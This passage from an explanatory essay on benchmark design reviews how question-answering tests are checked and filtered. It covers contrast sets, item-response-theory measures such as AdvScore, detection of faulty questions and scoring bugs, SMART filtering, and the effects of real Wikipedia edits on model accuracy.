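If MTMSN's success on an original question were independent of its success on an edited version, it would answer both correctly about 0.80 × 0.54 = 43% of the time. Its actual consistency was close to that, at 39%. The comparison is rough, because F1 gives partial credit and some sets have several edited versions, but it suggests that a right answer on DROP was weak evidence that the model could answer a slightly different question about the same facts.

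These losses are easier to interpret than an adversary's failures. Gardner and colleagues point out that their contrast sets are not explicitly adversarial. The experts didn't keep an edit because a model failed on it, so the drop doesn't include the chance errors that lower an adversary's score on questions selected because it got them wrong.

Contrast sets take skilled work to write and cover only the changes that experts think of. They also have the same gaps as the original test. If an adversary has already removed most questions about dates, editing the remaining questions won't replace the lost ones. People also need to answer the edited versions, because a hasty edit can make a passage contradict itself.

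### Item response theory

A hard question is more useful if people can answer it and models can't. Comparing the percentages of people and models who get it right is a start, but this doesn't show why the rest get it wrong. Half of all test-takers may fail a question because it is difficult, or because bad wording leaves the result to luck. Stronger test-takers tend to get a difficult question right, while success on a badly worded one depends little on ability.

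Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses this pattern. It gives each test-taker a skill β and each question two numbers. The difficulty θ is the skill at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discriminability γ is how sharply the chance rises with skill. The probability of a right answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ))).

Take two questions with a difficulty of 0, a strong test-taker with a skill of 1 and a weak one with a skill of −1:

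| Discriminability | Strong test-taker | Weak test-taker |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 88% | 12% |
| γ = 0.2 | 55% | 45% |

Both questions have an average success rate of 50%, but only the first separates the two test-takers. Nobody knows the skills or difficulties in advance, so a program estimates them together by looking for the values that make the recorded answers most probable.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, built a measure called AdvScore on this model. They take the people whose skill is above the human average and calculate their mean skill, then do the same for the models. For each question, the margin μ is the skilled humans' probability of a right answer minus the skilled models'. Two adjustments follow. The number δ measures how much the predicted chances of success vary among the most expert people, which they treat as a sign of ambiguity.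 The number κ rewards discriminability, and for a positive γ their definition simplifies to 1 − e^(−γ). The score is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

One of their examples asks which compass direction doesn't appear in the name of any US state. The people in the example answered "East", which is right, while some language models answered "South" or "West". Sung and colleagues give the question a margin of 0.142, a κ of 0.760 and a δ of 0.097, so the formula yields about 0.23. (The 0.250 that they print is the value without the discount for ambiguity.)

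A dataset's AdvScore is the average over its questions. They compared four datasets using ten models released between 2020 and 2024:

| Dataset | Margin μ | κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (trivia experts writing against several models) | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe (trivia) | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (fact-checking) | −0.05 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle (two-step factual questions) | −0.12 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

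FM2 and Bamboogle have been easier for skilled models than for skilled people since 2022. TrickMe had the highest score with the 2020 models, but its score then fell sharply. AdvQA's score fell least, but Sung and colleagues created the dataset themselves and gave prizes to the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScores. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so AdvQA's margin has probably shrunk since then.

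A comparison between people and models depends on which people take the test. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one person answered "No idea", while GPT-4 named James Cameron. Questions like this test memory more than reading, and people would have a fairer chance if the test gave them a passage to read.

AdvScore is also better at judging whole datasets than at finding individual questions that only models get wrong, because it places people and models on a single scale of skill. If skilled people rank above skilled models on that scale, the formula gives the people an advantage on every question with a positive γ, and only the size of the advantage varies. Identifying questions that people find easy because of one particular ability requires a statistical model that includes several kinds of skill.

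### Questions with suspicious answer patterns

Item response theory can also help find faulty questions. Models that do well on the whole test should normally do at least as well as weaker models on any one question. If the best models get a question wrong and the worst get it right, the question or its scoring may be at fault.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a procedure in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They start from the common practice of reporting a model's average score. They prove that if this average captures everything the test measures about a model, the answers must follow a version of item response theory in which all questions discriminate equally well, so success on one question can't be negatively correlated with success on another. They calculate each question's average correlation with all the others and send the questions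 with the lowest values to an expert.

They tested this on nine benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, with answers from 40 to 91 models on each. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions per benchmark. On the benchmark with the highest rate, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. (Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a university news article, gives 84% as the overall figure, but in the paper it is the maximum.) For comparison, earlier reviewers had found 88 invalid questions among 997 in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so a random sample of 50 would contain about four.

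Some of the faults were in the scoring program. One GSM8K question gives the prices of popsicles and ice cream bars in dollars and cents and asks for the total. The program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so it penalised models for using the question's notation. A reviewer who read only the questions would have missed this. Similar scoring faults spoiled DROP's leaderboard results in 2023.

The method can have high precision and still miss many of the flaws. If a benchmark has 88 bad questions, reviewing 50 questions must miss at least 38 of the bad ones. The method also can't detect a wrong reference answer that every model contradicts, because results that don't vary can't correlate with anything. Adversarial filters tend to keep exactly such questions. Vendrow and colleagues' inspection of every question that any model missed would catch them, but it requires much more reading. It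 also misses some flaws, since the expert who worked with Truong and colleagues found 16 invalid GSM8K questions that Vendrow and colleagues had overlooked.

A valid question can look suspicious if it needs a different skill from the rest of the test. In DROP, for example, a question about who did something may require different abilities from one about subtracting field goals. Truong and colleagues recommend running the check with 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Few designers have that many when they first release a dataset, so the check is more practical once a public leaderboard has collected the answers.

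### Removing questions without changing the ranking

A filter can also aim to shorten a test while preserving its results. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, used seven open models from different organisations to remove three kinds of question:

1. Easy questions, which all seven models answer correctly with a confidence above 0.8. A random tenth of these stay in the test.
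2. Probably contaminated questions, meaning ones that the models may have seen in training. All seven must pick the right option with the same confidence when they see only the answer options.
3. Near-duplicates. A program groups questions with very similar meanings and removes half of each group.

They applied the filter to three multiple-choice tests and compared the rankings of 29 models before and after. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

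| Test | Questions before | Questions after | Best model's accuracy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 93.9% → 83.0% | 0.951 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 84.1% → 74.3% | 0.978 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 88.5% → 84.5% | 0.965 |

A tau of 0.951 across 29 models means that only about ten of the 406 model pairs changed order. Rankings were much less stable when Phang and colleagues filtered against a single strong adversary.

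A stable ranking after filtering is partly guaranteed, because removing questions that two models both answer correctly can't change their order. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and another answers 880. Removing 600 questions that both got right leaves 300 and 280 correct answers out of 400, or 75% and 70%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 5, but it is still a difference of 20 questions. The filter saves computing time and leaves more room for scores to improve, but it doesn't make the comparison more reliable or show that the remaining questions are valid.

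Comparing test scores with an outside measure gives some independent evidence. Gupta and colleagues used ChatBot Arena, a site that ranks models by which responses people prefer. On ARC, filtering raised the correlation from 0.783 to 0.845, while removing the same number of questions at random lowered it slightly. On the other two tests, the correlation barely changed.

The second step is essentially a partial-input test, interpreted differently. When a model picks the right option without seeing the question, Gupta and colleagues infer that it saw the item in training, but the wording of the options could also reveal the answer. Either is a good reason to remove the question. Wrong reference answers are a bigger problem. Gupta and colleagues warn that this filter, too, may increase the proportion of wrong reference answers, and their attempt to remove these automatically didn't work well.

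### Real edits to Wikipedia

Experts invent the changes in contrast sets, but Wikipedia's editing history supplies changes that people made for their own reasons. SQuAD, Quoref and many other datasets take their passages from Wikipedia. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Yulong Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced benchmark passages with edited versions and kept the questions and reference answers the same. They used an edited passage only if the reference answers still appeared in it word for word.

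Ordinary edits made little difference to scores across their full SQuAD data. Sixteen fine-tuned models, including BERT and RoBERTa, lost at most 1.5% of their F1. Most of the newer language models they tested also lost less than 1.5%, though one lost 5.4%.

They also built two smaller "challenge" sets from passages where an edit had made the fine-tuned models fail. GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one set and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the other, although its answers had not been used to choose the questions. One passage lists notable graduates of the University of Chicago, and the question is which Goldman Sachs CEO was among them. The answer is Jon Corzine. Editors later added more names, including Jon Winkelreid, the CEO of another firm and a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 then switched to Winkelreid, the kind of distractor that Jia and Liang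 wrote on purpose.

However, it is hard to attribute the drops in score on these sets to bad reading. When people checked 210 cases from SQuAD 2.0 in which an edit had made a fine-tuned model fail, they could still give the recorded answer in 86% of them. If the other 14% were flawed and that rate is typical of the challenge sets, flawed questions could account for all of GPT-4o's drop.

On other datasets, Wu and colleagues measured how often a response contained the reference answer. These are the average changes for 13 small and medium-sized open models, relative to their original scores:

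| Dataset | Change after edits |
|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | −3.9% |
| HotpotQA | −4.7% |
| TyDi QA (English) | −8.6% |
| *Beat the AI*, BiDAF set | −11.0% |
| *Beat the AI*, BERT set | −12.7% |
| *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa set | −11.1% |
| DROP | −22.2% |

The adversarial sets and DROP lost the most, which might mean that harder questions depend on more details of the passage. But DROP's figure needs particular caution because some of its reference answers may be wrong. If a question asks for the difference between two populations and an editor updates one of them, the right answer changes. The old answer may still occur elsewhere in the passage by coincidence, in which case the question stays in the test with the old answer as its reference. The human check covered only SQuAD 2.0, so nobody knows how common this is.

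In a follow-up, *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) examined whether models read a passage better when it resembles text from their training. They used eight language models with public training data, measured how similar each edited passage was to the version in that data, and left out questions that a model could answer without the passage. Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On BoolQ, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 71.1% on the most similar passages and 12.5% on the least similar. People's accuracy did not consistently decline, so the edited passages were apparently still clear enough to answer from.

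A score of 12.5% on yes/no questions is far below the 50% that guessing would give, probably because of how the questions were selected. The only questions kept were ones the model had got wrong without a passage, so a model that ignored the passage and repeated its first answer would score zero. OLMo 2 seems to have mostly done that when the passage was unfamiliar. This suggests that part of the score on a well-known Wikipedia passage comes from the model having seen it before, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters, the largest tested. The study couldn't include the leading commercial models because their training data is secret.

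### What a dataset paper should disclose

Outsiders can run several of these checks themselves, but only the designers know how they selected the questions. A few details would let readers judge how much of a test's difficulty came from the adversary:

| What to disclose | What readers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The adversary's exact version and training data, the rule for counting an answer as wrong, and whether writers saw its answers | Which weaknesses the writers could exploit, and whether nearly right answers counted as failures |
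| The adversary's accuracy before selection, and the scores of copies retrained with new random seeds | How much of its low score is bad luck |
| The rejected questions and their answers | Which skills the filter removed from the test |
| A set that similar people wrote on the same passages without a model | How the adversary changed what people wrote |
| How many people checked each question, how many questions they rejected, and the estimated share of wrong answers among those that remain | The highest score a perfect reader could reach |
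| How the human score was measured, and on which questions | Whether "above human" means anything |

Rejected questions are easy to release, but benchmarks often leave them out, though HotpotQA kept its own. Benchmark designers should estimate the number of wrong answers from the final test, not the original pool of questions.

Kaushik and Lipton want every paper that introduces a dataset to report question-only and passage-only scores and to test how much of the passage a model needs. They also want papers on new models to report the same two scores, because an apparent advance in matching questions to passages may only be better guessing from the passage. They suspect that publishing discourages this, because a dataset paper may be more likely to be accepted if it omits unflattering results. Truong and his colleague Sanmi Koyejo want designers to give up what they call "publish-and-forget"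 and keep improving tests after release. Stanford HAI reports that most of the benchmark organisations the pair approached agreed that reliable tests are needed but were reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.
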